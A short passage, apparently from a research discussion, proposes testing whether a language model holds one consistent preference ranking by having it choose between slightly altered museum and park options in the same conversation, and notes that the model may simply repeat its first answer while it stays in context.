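Researchers could try to distinguish between these by asking a model to choose between A and B+, then between A+ and B, in the same conversation. If the model keeps one ranking throughout, it should choose the museum both times or the park both times. If it has a gap in its preferences and fills it anew with each answer, it should switch about half the time. But a model may also repeat itself because its first answer is still in the conversation, so only frequent switching would be informative.
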